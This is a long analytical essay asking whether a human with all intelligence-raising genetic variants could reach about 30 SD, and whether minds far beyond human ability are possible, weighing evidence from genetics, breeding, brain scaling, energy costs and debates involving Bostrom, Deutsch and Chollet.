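Nobody has ever had nearly all the genetic variants that favour intelligence, although each variant is present in someone alive today. We can ask how intelligent a child with nearly all of them would be, what kind of brain the child would need, and how many descendants they would leave in a population of early humans.

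### How far existing variants could combine

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argues that such a child would be far more intelligent than anyone in history. Suppose that people differ at $N$ places in the genome. At each place, a person has either a favourable version of the DNA, which adds one unit to intelligence, or an unfavourable version, which adds nothing. If the two versions are equally common and independent of what a person has elsewhere, conceiving a child is like tossing $N$ coins. The average person has $N/2$ favourable versions, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}/2$, while the best possible genome has all $N$. Its distance above the mean, in standard deviations, is

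$$\frac{N - N/2}{\sqrt{N}/2} = \sqrt{N}.$$

With 10,000 places, the average person has 5,000 favourable versions and the standard deviation (SD) is 50, so a genome with all 10,000 would be 100 SD above average. Hsu puts the mathematician John von Neumann at about 6 SD above average. In this model, he would have had about 300 more favourable versions than the average person and still lacked about 4,700.

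Chance will never produce the best genome. The odds against tossing 10,000 heads in a row run to more than 3,000 digits. Even a combination of a few variants can be very rare. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance that a person carries ten particular protective variants against Alzheimer's disease at one in two billion. So the fact that nobody has ever had an extreme genome doesn't show that one would fail.

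The figure of 10,000 is a rough estimate. Hsu compared DNA from several thousand people to see how much more two people's genomes differed when their scores were further apart. He found about 40 extra differences per standard deviation, but the random error was between 50 and 100. He could conclude only that $N$ is probably not much larger than 10,000, since a larger number would have given a clear signal. The distance depends on the square root of $N$, so errors in the estimate matter less, and a tenth as many variants would still give 32 SD.

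Hsu's own account of these variants implies a distance well below 100 SD. He argues that selection has made most unfavourable versions rare, so the average person already has most of the favourable ones. If each unfavourable version has frequency $p$, the distance becomes $\sqrt{Np/(1-p)}$, which is 33 SD when $p$ is 10%.

Two further corrections cancel out. People have two copies of each chromosome, which raises the figure to 47. But if genes account for only half of the variation in test scores, 47 genetic standard deviations equal 33 ordinary ones. The figure would be lower if some variants matter more than others, so let us say that the child's genes predict a level 30 SD above the mean. That would convert to an IQ of 550, but IQ only ranks people. The 30 SD figure describes how many favourable variants the child has, weighted by how much each one matters among ordinary people.

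### Does the sum still work that far out?

Height shows that such sums must eventually fail. Visscher and colleagues report that about 12,000 places in the genome are known to be associated with height, and that heights predicted from them have a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres. By the simple formula, a genome with every height-increasing version would add 4.4 metres to the average and produce a person about six metres tall, while a genome with all the opposite versions would produce a person with a height of minus 2.7 metres.

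Hsu has good reasons to think that genetic effects on intelligence add up among ordinary people. The IQs of identical twins who grew up apart correlate at 0.77, and those of siblings who grew up apart at 0.38. Siblings share about half of the variants that differ between people, so if effects add, their correlation should be about half that of identical twins, as it is here. If intelligence depended on special combinations of genes, siblings would resemble each other less, because they would seldom share a whole combination.

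Rarity also hides interactions between genes. Two unfavourable versions might do much more harm together than separately, but if each has a frequency of 10%, they will occur together only 1% of the time. Most differences between people will then look like a simple sum of gene effects, even if many genes interact. This is why breeders can predict traits such as milk yield by adding up effects, but their success is weak evidence that the same method would work for genomes far outside the usual range.

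In Hsu's example, the average person has 1,000 unfavourable versions, someone 3 SD above the mean has about 900, and someone 3 SD below has about 1,100. Nearly all our evidence comes from people with between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable versions, whereas the imagined child has almost no unfavourable versions.

A small departure from additivity could go unnoticed in that range. Suppose, for illustration, that a predicted level of $z$ SD produces an actual level of $20(1-e^{-z/20})$ SD. A person with a predicted level of 3 SD would reach 2.8, about three IQ points lower. The child with a predicted level of 30 SD would reach only 15.5, and no genome could produce a level above 20.

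Recent work gives some reason to expect such departures. *Polygenic backgrounds influence phenotypic consequences of variants in cells, individuals, and populations* (2026) argues that geneticists should think of each variant as having a range of effects, because the rest of the genome can make a person more or less sensitive to it. That work concerns disease, and Visscher and colleagues note that most genetic variation in humans and laboratory animals seems to be additive. But they also warn that harmful interactions between two rare variants could go unnoticed because so few people have both.

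Variants that affect intelligence also affect other traits, and small side effects could compound, as in the example of the ten heart genes. Visscher and colleagues say that an embryo edited for a large change in one trait might not survive. Hsu's view is more hopeful, because if most unfavourable variants are damage, removing them should also improve health. But repairing damage only restores lost function, so in that case the best genome might produce an exceptionally healthy and clever human rather than something far beyond us.

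### What breeders have done to maize and chickens

Breeders have often moved a population far outside its original range. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow on an experiment, begun in the late nineteenth century, in which breeders selected maize for high or low oil content. After more than 100 generations, the two lines differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and oil content in the high line was still rising. The lines had moved in opposite directions, so neither was that far from where it started. Hsu also points out that wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild chicken ever reached.

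Since 1957, researchers at Virginia Tech have bred one line of chickens for high weight at 56 days old and another for low weight. *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens* gives the founders' average weights as 878 grams for males and 708 grams for females. After 40 generations, the heavy line averaged 1,522 grams and the light line 181 grams, according to *Imputation-Based Fine-Mapping Suggests That Most QTL in an Outbred Chicken Advanced Intercross*. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* reports that by the 57th generation the heavy birds weighed 16 times as much as the light ones.

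The founders came from seven partly inbred lines of a single breed. Even this small share of the variation in chickens was enough to produce birds unlike any of their ancestors, which strongly supports Hsu's claim that ordinary variation can combine into extreme types.

Chickens in the heavy line overeat so much that their keepers have to ration their food, and some chicks in the light line eat so little that they die. In the 44th generation, the experimenters started new lines from both groups and let the birds mate at random. Natural selection then removed some of the variants that the breeders had accumulated. Modern farm turkeys have such large breasts that they can hardly mate, so farmers inseminate them artificially. A breeder can keep a trait far beyond the level natural selection favors, but only by helping the animals survive or reproduce.

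Some lines stop responding to selection. *Genome-wide standing variation facilitates long-term response to bidirectional selection for antibody response* describes chickens selected for a strong or weak immune reaction to an injection. The strong line was still changing, while the weak line seemed to have plateaued, possibly because of a threshold in how chickens react to it.

Nobody has selected animals for general intelligence for anywhere near 100 generations. The closest classic experiment began in the 1920s, when the psychologist Robert Tryon bred one group of rats for making few errors in a maze and another for making many. The groups' performance diverged within about seven generations, and further selection added little. Later tests showed that the low-error rats, known as "bright", were not better at every kind of maze or problem. These results are discouraging for Hsu's argument,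 but Tryon used a small population and selected for success in one maze.

Weight, oil and eggs are also simple quantities. A hen can lay more eggs by repeating an existing process more often, while better reasoning may need many parts of the brain to change together. The breeding experiments make it likely that people well beyond the present human range are possible, but they are much weaker evidence for 30 SD.

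### Could geneticists edit the variants instead?

Gene editing could assemble in one generation a combination of variants that breeding would take many generations to reach. Visscher and colleagues modelled this for common diseases, assuming that the variants associated with a disease cause it. In their model, changing the ten most important variants for each disease in an embryo cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, and that of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%. Five edits lowered LDL cholesterol, the kind that promotes heart disease, by about five standard deviations.

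Cholesterol is unusually easy to change because a few rare variants have large protective effects. By comparison, ten edits moved blood pressure by only about one standard deviation. Intelligence would be harder still, because geneticists know of no variants that raise it by comparable amounts. Most variants associated with complex traits have effects below about 1% of a standard deviation. At 1% each, a shift of 30 standard deviations would require 3,000 successful changes.

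Each edit risks damaging the genome elsewhere. Suppose one edit in five causes an unwanted mutation, and each such mutation reduces reproduction by 0.1%. After 3,000 edits, the child would have about 600 unwanted mutations, and its expected reproduction would be $0.999^{600}$, or 55% of normal. Even if editing were accurate enough to avoid this, we would also need to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that the scores used for such predictions partly reflect people's social circumstances. If a variant is linked to intelligence only because it is common in prosperous regions, changing it would not make a child more intelligent.

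Visscher and colleagues think it could be possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants in an embryo in about 30 years. The co-founders of an embryo-editing project are more optimistic, and their blog post *How to Make Superbabies* (2025) sets out a technical plan for large-scale heritable editing of traits that include intelligence. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that people at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley were openly interested in engineering smarter children, and that Hsu told them future historians would single out the meeting.

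The laboratory work is far less ambitious. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a company testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos in the hope of correcting single-gene diseases. US law forbids using edited embryos to make babies. Nobody has shown that even a modest edit for intelligence would work.

### Why a larger brain gains less and less

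Brain size accounts for only a small part of the differences in intelligence among living people. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. If we took this as the effect of volume itself, a gain of 30 SD in intelligence would require an increase of 125 SD in volume. At roughly 120 cubic centimetres per SD, that is 15,000 cubic centimetres of extra brain, or more than ten times what we have. Most of the child's advantage would therefore have to come from better wiring or better neurons, which also have limits.

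A brain with more neurons needs more connections. If each of $U$ units sent a fibre to every other unit, there would be $U(U-1)$ fibres, and doubling the units would roughly quadruple the fibres. Real brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to a smaller share of the others. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports that the human cerebrum has about six times as many long insulated fibres as a rhesus monkey's, but only about three times as many processing units.

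These fibres make up most of the brain's white matter. White matter's share of brain volume rises from 9% in pygmy marmosets to about 35% in humans, and if the trend continued, it would reach about half in a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Each addition to the brain therefore contains a smaller proportion of the tissue that does the computing than the last.

A larger brain also has to send signals farther. Doubling a brain's volume makes every path in it about 26% longer. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster. To cover a 26% longer path in the same time, an axon would have to be 59% wider, and it would then fill 3.2 times the space. If the larger brain also had twice as many axons, they would fill more than six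 times the space they did before, although the brain's volume had only doubled.

Fatty insulation called myelin reduces the problem. In insulated fibres, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, so the wiring would need only four times the space, which is still twice as much for each unit of brain. For the most part, large brains have evolved to work with some delay and are divided into specialised areas, so that fewer signals have to travel far. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that some features of large brains that look like signs of intelligence, such as the different roles of the left and right hemispheres, may instead be ways of coping with size.

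Smaller neurons would shorten the distances. Primates already have an advantage here, because their neurons are only slightly larger in species with larger brains. When brain mass doubles between primate species, the number of neurons also roughly doubles, but in rodents it rises by only about 60%. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing about 45 kilograms.

But axons cannot shrink indefinitely. They carry signals by opening protein valves called ion channels, which heat can also open at random. A few accidental openings make no difference in a thick axon, which has many channels, but a single one can set off a false signal in a very thin axon. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons are close to this and probably produce about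 six false signals a second. Slightly thinner axons would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but neurons would need more energy to open them.

Heat is probably a looser limit. A brain with ten times the volume would produce about ten times the heat but have only 4.6 times the surface area. But blood does most of the cooling, and a larger heart could pump more of it. Hofman cites calculations by Peter Cochrane and colleagues suggesting that heat and energy alone would not stop the brain from growing to at least ten times its present size.

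Better wiring might also raise intelligence without enlarging the brain. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues reported that people with more direct paths between brain areas had higher IQs. Their sample was very small, though, and in 2018 Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues found no such relationship in more than 1,000 people. We therefore don't know how much intelligence a better arrangement of the same number of neurons could add.

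### Hofman's maximum

Hofman used these trends to estimate where growth would stop being worthwhile. He fitted separate curves to the grey and white matter of monkeys, apes and humans and extended both to larger brains. Whatever volume remains is available for the subcortical parts, such as the brainstem and cerebellum. Constants that roughly reproduce his results give

$$S(V) = V - 0.42\,V^{0.985} - 0.071\,V^{1.241},$$

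where $V$ is brain volume and $S$ is the volume left for the subcortical parts, both in cubic centimetres. At first $S$ grows with the brain. It peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the human volume, and then falls because white matter takes up more and more space. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, nothing is left. Hofman concludes that a primate brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at the peak and becomes less efficient beyond it.

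The estimate is very sensitive to the white matter curve. Hofman gives the exponent as 1.241, plus or minus 0.020. If we keep the curve fixed at the size of a monkey's brain and change the exponent by that margin, the peak moves to about 2,500 cubic centimetres at one extreme and 5,400 at the other. No living primate has a brain close to even the lower figure, so we cannot check the curve at those sizes.

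The peak is also the wrong measure of intelligence, because it shows only the brain size at which the subcortical parts would be largest. Hofman has to assume that thinking declines when those parts start to shrink, even though the cortex would still be growing. A primate with a brain of 4,000 cubic centimetres might manage well with a smaller subcortical share, or evolve a different arrangement. Hofman accepts that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve, but he sees no gradual path to improvement within the existing design.

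Other calculations have given different answers. John Prothero and John Sundsten found that the total area of the openings through which fibres reach the folds of the cortex would be greatest at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Cochrane's group estimated that processing ability would peak at about twice our brain volume, and that ours is only 20 to 30% below that peak. If so, the optimal brain would process 25 to 43% more than ours. All three estimates allow for a larger brain, which seems to conflict with Hofman's remark that human evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence.

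Elephants have brains of about 4,500 cubic centimetres and sperm whales of about 8,000, so very large brains can at least work. But their neurons are larger and further apart than those of primates. Laughlin doubts there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead. The evidence supports his view better than it supports any particular maximum. A primate with a brain twice as large as ours might be somewhat cleverer, but enlargement alone is very unlikely to give the child its 30 SD.

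### The food bill

A primate with a larger brain would also have to get enough extra food to fuel it. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, the rate used earlier to calculate feeding times, a 70-kilogram adult at rest would have the following energy needs.

| Number of neurons | Brain's daily energy | Whole body's daily energy | Hours of feeding at an ape's rate | Hours at 500 kcal an hour |
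|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 billion (human) | 516 kcal | 2,210 kcal | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| 172 billion (double) | 1,032 kcal | 2,726 kcal | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| 860 billion (ten times) | 5,160 kcal | 6,854 kcal | 28.9 | 13.7 |

An ape would need to forage for 29 hours a day to feed the largest brain. A skilled forager could do it in nearly 14, which would leave little time to sleep, look after children or use that intelligence for anything else. Hofman puts the human brain's power at 15 watts, or only 310 kilocalories a day, so the brain's part of the energy requirement could be two fifths lower. It could also be higher, because communication between neurons accounts for about 80% of the energy that the human cortex uses, and longer or thicker fibres would add to that.

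A good forager could seemingly find enough food to support twice as many neurons, but not ten times as many, at least until there are farms and shops. Children with such brains might also depend on their parents for much longer than ours do, which would push the lineage towards the grey ceiling.

### How quickly selection would get there

Suppose instead that better wiring gives the child its intelligence with no extra food at all. Selection could still take a very long time to produce such an animal. Breeders predict change from one generation to the next with

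$$R = h^2 S,$$

where $S$ is the difference between the average of those who become parents, weighted by their number of offspring, and the average of the whole population. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the variation that parents pass on through additive genetic effects, and $R$ is the resulting change in the population's average.

If each extra standard deviation of intelligence brings 1% more offspring, the selection differential $S$ is about 0.01 SD. With a heritability of 0.5, the average rises by 0.005 SD per generation and takes 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, to rise by one standard deviation. A breeder who bred only from the most intelligent tenth of each generation would apply selection about 175 times as strong.

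Ancient DNA suggests that this pace is realistic. The enlarged version of Akbari and Reich's study, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), covers 15,836 people. It puts the rise in variants now associated with cognitive performance at about one standard deviation over 10,000 years, or about 400 generations. That is half the speed of the example, and what these variants did in the past is still unclear.

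Selection may not have changed every mental ability. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* used remains from 3,244 ancient West Eurasians who lived up to about 19,000 years ago. A genetic score for general cognition rose substantially over that time, but one part of the score stayed the same. That part comes from DNA regions that changed rapidly early in human evolution, which the study links to language. Selection may have finished improving those regions long before, or any further gain may have brought a disadvantage that offset it.

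If intelligence rose by one standard deviation every 200 generations, a rise of 30 standard deviations would take 6,000 generations. That is about 150,000 years, half the time *Homo sapiens* has existed. The slowness of selection therefore cannot explain why no primate has reached such a level over millions of years. Either the benefit of greater intelligence usually ran out, its drawbacks grew, or the necessary variation was missing.

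### What happens beyond the optimum

We can see the effect of growing drawbacks with an invented cost curve. Let $z$ be an individual's intelligence in standard deviations above the starting average, and let the logarithm of its expected number of offspring change by

$$\ln w = 0.02z - 0.005z^2.$$

The first term is the benefit of intelligence and the second is its drawbacks. The curve peaks where $0.02 - 0.01z = 0$, at $z = 2$. An individual's reproduction relative to that peak is $e^{-0.005(z-2)^2}$.

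| Intelligence above the starting average | Reproduction relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 0 SD | 98% |
| 2 SD | 100% |
| 5 SD | 96% |
| 10 SD | 73% |
| 20 SD | 20% |
| 30 SD | 2% |

In this model, the child would have about one fiftieth as many offspring as someone at the optimum. Even if it had children, its intelligence would quickly disappear from the family, because sexual reproduction breaks up an exceptional genome whether or not that genome reduces fertility. If the partner in each generation were at 2 SD, the child's children would average 16 SD, its grandchildren 9 and its great-grandchildren 5.5, with the advantage over the partner halving each time.

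The 2% figure depends entirely on the invented numbers. If the fitness penalty were ten times smaller, the optimum would be at 20 SD, and an individual at 30 SD would still have 95% of the peak number of offspring. Visscher and colleagues used a similar model, in which fitness falls as a trait moves away from an optimum, and also found that large edits could be very harmful if selection against extremes is strong. Nobody knows how strong it is for intelligence. Under the first curve, people at 3 SD would have only 0.5% fewer children than those at 2 SD, which would be almost impossible to detect because so few people score that high. We therefore cannot tell from ordinary human populations which curve is closer to the truth.

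### A genius with no one to learn from

Even a healthy brain that needed little energy might be of limited use to a lone genius in the Stone Age. In a population of 10,000, the cleverest ordinary person would be about 3.7 SD above the mean, more than 26 SD below the child. The child would have no books, schools or mathematics, and nobody around who already understood the problems the child could solve.

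Language shows how much a mind depends on other people. Deaf children who grow up among hearing relatives and without a sign language invent their own gestures, but these lack much of the structure of a full language. In Nicaragua, a new sign language appeared only after schools brought many deaf children together from the late 1970s onwards. A child of extreme intelligence might get further alone, but it would still need other people to develop a language with, and if its mother were like *Australopithecus*, it might never acquire one.

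Much of the knowledge that keeps foragers alive is also difficult to work out from scratch. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived successfully. They were eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha knew how to prepare safely. As the explorers prepared it, the fern probably destroyed the vitamin B1 in their bodies. A much cleverer person might have noticed the problem sooner, but reasoning can't make a plant grow faster or show what next winter will be like, so a hypothesis about the seasons would still take a year to test.

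The same applies to tools. The child might understand that metal would make a better knife, but it would first have to find ore, build a furnace and make everything needed for the furnace. If it spent ten years on this, its neighbours would spend those years gathering food and raising children with stone tools.

Some inventions, such as a trap or a bow, could feed the inventor's family better within weeks. But neighbours can copy a trap without being able to invent one, and once they do, the inventor's children no longer have an advantage over theirs. Selection favours inventors only as far as they or their relatives benefit more than everyone else, perhaps through a head start, higher status or secrets they keep. Culture therefore lets a whole group gain from one clever person while weakening selection for such cleverness. Once there is a large body of knowledge to master, however, culture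 can strengthen that selection.

So a single lineage of primates that must find their own food and attract their own mates is very unlikely to evolve an intelligence 30 SD above ours. Some of the obstacles are reproductive, and a human institution could remove them by feeding and teaching the child and helping it to reproduce, much as farmers do for turkeys. The delays and noise in the brain's fibres would remain, since they come from axons and ion channels. A mind that sent its signals by some other means would not share these limits.

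## Whether minds far beyond the human range are possible

How far a mind without axons could surpass ours depends partly on which kind of greater intelligence is meant. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes ways of being more intelligent by comparing them to the ways one baker can be better than another, such as baking faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

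### Four ways to be more intelligent

A mind could do everything a human mind does, only faster. At 1,000 times our speed, it would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours.

It could also have more working memory. People can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once, so we have to work through a complicated argument in pieces and rely on notes for the rest.

Minds can also work in greater numbers, but this helps mainly with tasks they can divide up. Ten people searching the internet for a fact would find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person working ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner.

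Finally, a mind could reason in ways that no human could follow. Bostrom uses the term "quality superintelligence" for a mind that can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, and he explains it by comparison with animals. A chimpanzee with more time, paper or companions would still not learn algebra. Some mind might be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's.

A mind with one of these advantages would not necessarily have the others. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapts a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. Bostrom thinks that a mind with any one advantage could eventually build minds with the others, but it could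 do so only if all of these advantages are possible.

Anyone who claims that no mind could be far more intelligent than ours must therefore rule out all four, or explain why some of them should not count as intelligence.

### Limits that belong to brains

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit because they depend on one very specific organ, the brain. He points to limits on the brain's size, energy supply, memory, reliability, and rate of input and output. Its neurons also fire at most a few hundred times a second, and its signals travel at no more than a few hundred metres a second.

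Nothing about thinking itself requires these figures. A computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times the rate at which a neuron fires. Light in a cable travels about a million times as fast as a nerve signal. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and people can copy its programs exactly, which nobody can do with a brain.

Neurons are slow, but billions of them work at once, so the ratio of ten million does not mean that a machine would think ten million times as fast. Hutter cites estimates that the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ calculations a second. If each chip component does one calculation per tick, matching one brain takes 500,000 to five million components. The advantage in speed is still real, because an engineer can add more components to a machine, which a mother cannot do with the neurons in her child's brain.

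Carlsmith's argument strongly supports the possibility of greater speed, memory and numbers, since engineers have already removed the relevant limits in machines. It is weaker evidence for better reasoning, because removing a limit helps only if that limit was what held the mind back. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as we do, most of them in the cerebellum, but is not three times as intelligent. Carlsmith also points to the range of ability among people and across species, which shows that minds have differed in quality at levels below ours. This gives us some reason to expect further differences above our level, but no way to tell how large they could be.

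### Are we close to the minimum for a civilisation?

Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*). He says we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were the best species for it.

The Technically Exists blog post *How intelligent are we?* gives a version of the reasoning. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to evolve from something like a chimpanzee's into ours, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If our ancestors started to build a civilisation as soon as they were clever enough, evolution has had little time since then to make us cleverer, so we should still be close to the minimum intelligence needed to build one. Had intelligence risen steadily for five million years, the last 12,000 would account for only 0.24% of the gap between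 those ancestors and us.

The weak point in the argument is the phrase "as soon as". If a growing child takes biscuits from a high shelf on the first day she can reach it, we can infer the shelf's height from her height that day. But if her parents only began keeping biscuits there when she was 15, her height when she first takes one tells us very little about how high the shelf is.

The history of farming suggests that the rewards of human intelligence came long after the intelligence itself. People began to farm independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, all within several thousand years. By then, the ancestors of the New Guineans had lived apart from the others for about 50,000 years. It would be a strange coincidence if each population had separately become clever enough at almost the same time. More likely, their common ancestors were already clever enough,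 and farming had to wait for something else, perhaps the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post, similarly argues that people 10,000 years ago had brains capable of far more than they achieved, but nobody had yet worked out what those brains could have learned.

A delay alone weakens Bostrom's argument only slightly. If our ancestors crossed the threshold 50,000 years ago, steady growth would have carried us past it by 1% of the gap. If they crossed it when *Homo sapiens* appeared, about 300,000 years ago, the figure is 6%. But growth need not have been steady. If rivalry within groups drove intelligence upwards, as Humphrey proposed, it could have taken our ancestors well past what farming requires long before farming began. Ancient DNA from western Eurasia also suggests that evolution has continued since then.

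Even if humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation, the maximum possible intelligence could be just above ours. The blogger finds this unlikely, and it does seem so, because the minimum depends on how hard it is to farm and smelt metal, which has no obvious connection to the physics that sets the maximum. But this reasoning does not depend on knowing when farming began.

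Bostrom's argument is better as a reply to the common mistake of thinking that humans must be about as intelligent as a mind can be because we are the most intelligent species we know of. Whichever species first built a civilisation would have been the most intelligent it knew of, whether or not much better minds were possible.

### Could other minds differ from ours only in speed and memory?

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that minds could be much faster than ours and have much more memory, but denies that they could differ in any deeper way. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained.

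The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes David Deutsch's answer to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper long have. If we lack something that no such aid could provide, then part of the world is inexplicable to us, and he regards the belief that it is as an appeal to the supernatural.

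A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so it can imitate any other computer. Deutsch guesses that humans reached a similar universality in a single jump, and that a true artificial intelligence would have the same kind. If he is right, there would be no superhuman minds, only human-style thinking with more speed, working memory and automation.

His second possibility leaves out things that a larger mind could explain and we could not, without anything supernatural about them. Quantum theory, for example, can be explained even though no chimpanzee will ever grasp it. Deutsch would reply that humans, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers. Humans have understood much that they did not evolve to understand, which is good evidence that our reach is wide, but it cannot show that our reach is unlimited, because nobody knows which explanations humans have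 failed to think of.

All minds probably share one boundary. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) is confident that no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute a function that a universal computer cannot. A person with unlimited paper and time could compute the same functions as any machine, but a better machine can reach the answer in fewer steps, as quantum computers could when factoring large numbers.

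In practice, the number of steps can decide whether we get an answer at all. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a forum comment, asks whether quality might just be speed, since a human can carry out any program's steps by hand. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 million years to do what a machine with the brain's estimated capacity does in one second. Deutsch can call this a difference in speed, but the result is as far out of our reach as it would be if the difference were one of kind.

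*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar criticism. All universal computers can in theory run the same programs, but a pocket calculator with a few kilobytes of memory is less capable than a data centre. Deutsch might reply that we could add memory and processors to a human brain, but the result would be a different intelligence from the original, and perhaps a superior one.

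In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, Deutsch said that his computer is a very good approximation to a universal one. He acknowledged that it will eventually break down and that its memory is finite, but said he was not running into those limits. The dispute is about whether human brains run into theirs. A theory might make sense only to someone who can hold fifty interacting ideas in mind at once. We could write all fifty in a notebook, but we would still have to read them a few at a time.

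On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked how Deutsch's theory fits people who cannot manage basic tasks. Deutsch accepted that some people with brain damage would need better hardware. But if 24% of a population cannot do a task, he said, the cause is definitely their software, meaning what they have or have not learned. That does not follow, since at least as many people are short-sighted, and the fault there is in their eyes. In accepting the case of brain damage, he also concedes that poor hardware can put some explanations out of a person's reach. He would have to show that better hardware never brings new explanations within reach of a healthy brain, and his only evidence for that is the analogy with computers.

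### Supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage et al., 2017) parodies arguments that machines cannot surpass human intelligence by offering seven supposed proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that humans already have "universal largeness", since a person can become taller by standing on a chair or wider by putting on a thick sweater, and people have formed human towers 12 metres high. On this argument, no machine could be larger because no law of physics limits how large humans can become.

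Another proof is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because largeness could mean height, weight or volume. A third is that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone.

Even if humans could always add to their minds, it would not follow that nothing could surpass a human mind. The same reasoning appears in the joke that nothing could be larger than a person because people could always add chairs and sweaters. Ships are larger than people, so the reasoning must be faulty. A person with a computer may be able to match a superior mind, but that does not make the person's own mind its equal.

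The joke about measurement is a reply to the objection that intelligence has too many dimensions for one mind to exceed another. Carlsmith makes the same point with houses, which also differ in many ways, though a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. We do not need to agree on which kinds of problem matter most unless each mind outperforms the other on some of them. Garfinkel and colleagues give an example of such a mixed comparison with lamp posts, which exceed humans in height but not in much else.

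Universality is a real property of computers, but size has no equivalent, because reaching one height does not enable an object to reach every other. The parody about universal largeness therefore can't settle whether explanation has a threshold of the kind Deutsch describes. It also doesn't address limits on data or the chance that further gains in intelligence become harder and harder. Finally, the parody depends on our having seen large machines. Nobody has seen a mind far beyond ours in every respect, so we cannot reject an argument just because it implies that no such mind could exist.

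### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that a brain is only one part of what makes someone intelligent. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive for long. Most of our ability to solve problems comes from books, tools, institutions and other people. On this view, improving the brain alone would soon stop helping, because the body, the environment and these outside resources would stay the same.

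*Limits to Learning* takes a similar idea much further and puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none". Humans imitate constantly and so inherit thousands of years of discoveries. We teach small children to count to a hundred, but hardly any of us would have invented counting. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years before adopting a better system from abroad.

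This explains well why a lone genius in the Stone Age would have achieved so little, but it does not show that chimpanzees are as intelligent as we are. In the 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee alongside their own son, and she never learned to speak. Later chimpanzees in human homes and laboratories learned signs, but nothing close to a full language. They were surrounded by human culture and could not absorb it. If intelligence includes the ability to learn, it includes the ability to learn from others, and another mind could exceed us in that ability by as much as we exceed chimpanzees.

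Culture also changes with the minds that make it. A single improved person in our society would soon meet the limits that Chollet describes, but a million of them could build a society that suited them. Carlsmith makes this point about artificial systems, which could also form groups and develop new technology. Chollet's argument is therefore strongest against one isolated mind, and it leaves open how capable a population of better minds could become.

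### Waiting for data

The Stone Age genius would have had to wait a year to test an idea about the seasons, and modern researchers often have to wait too. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a project consists of thinking and the rest of waiting for results. A mind that thinks $k$ times as fast finishes the whole project faster by a factor of only

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

If a ten-year project is half thinking and half waiting, $f$ is 0.5. A mind 1,000 times as fast as ours would finish it in just over five years, and an infinitely fast one would finish less than two days sooner.

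Hutter describes the same problem from the fast mind's point of view. When the mind speeds up and the world does not, it gets less new information per hour of its own thinking. It can reflect longer on each observation, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of evidence.

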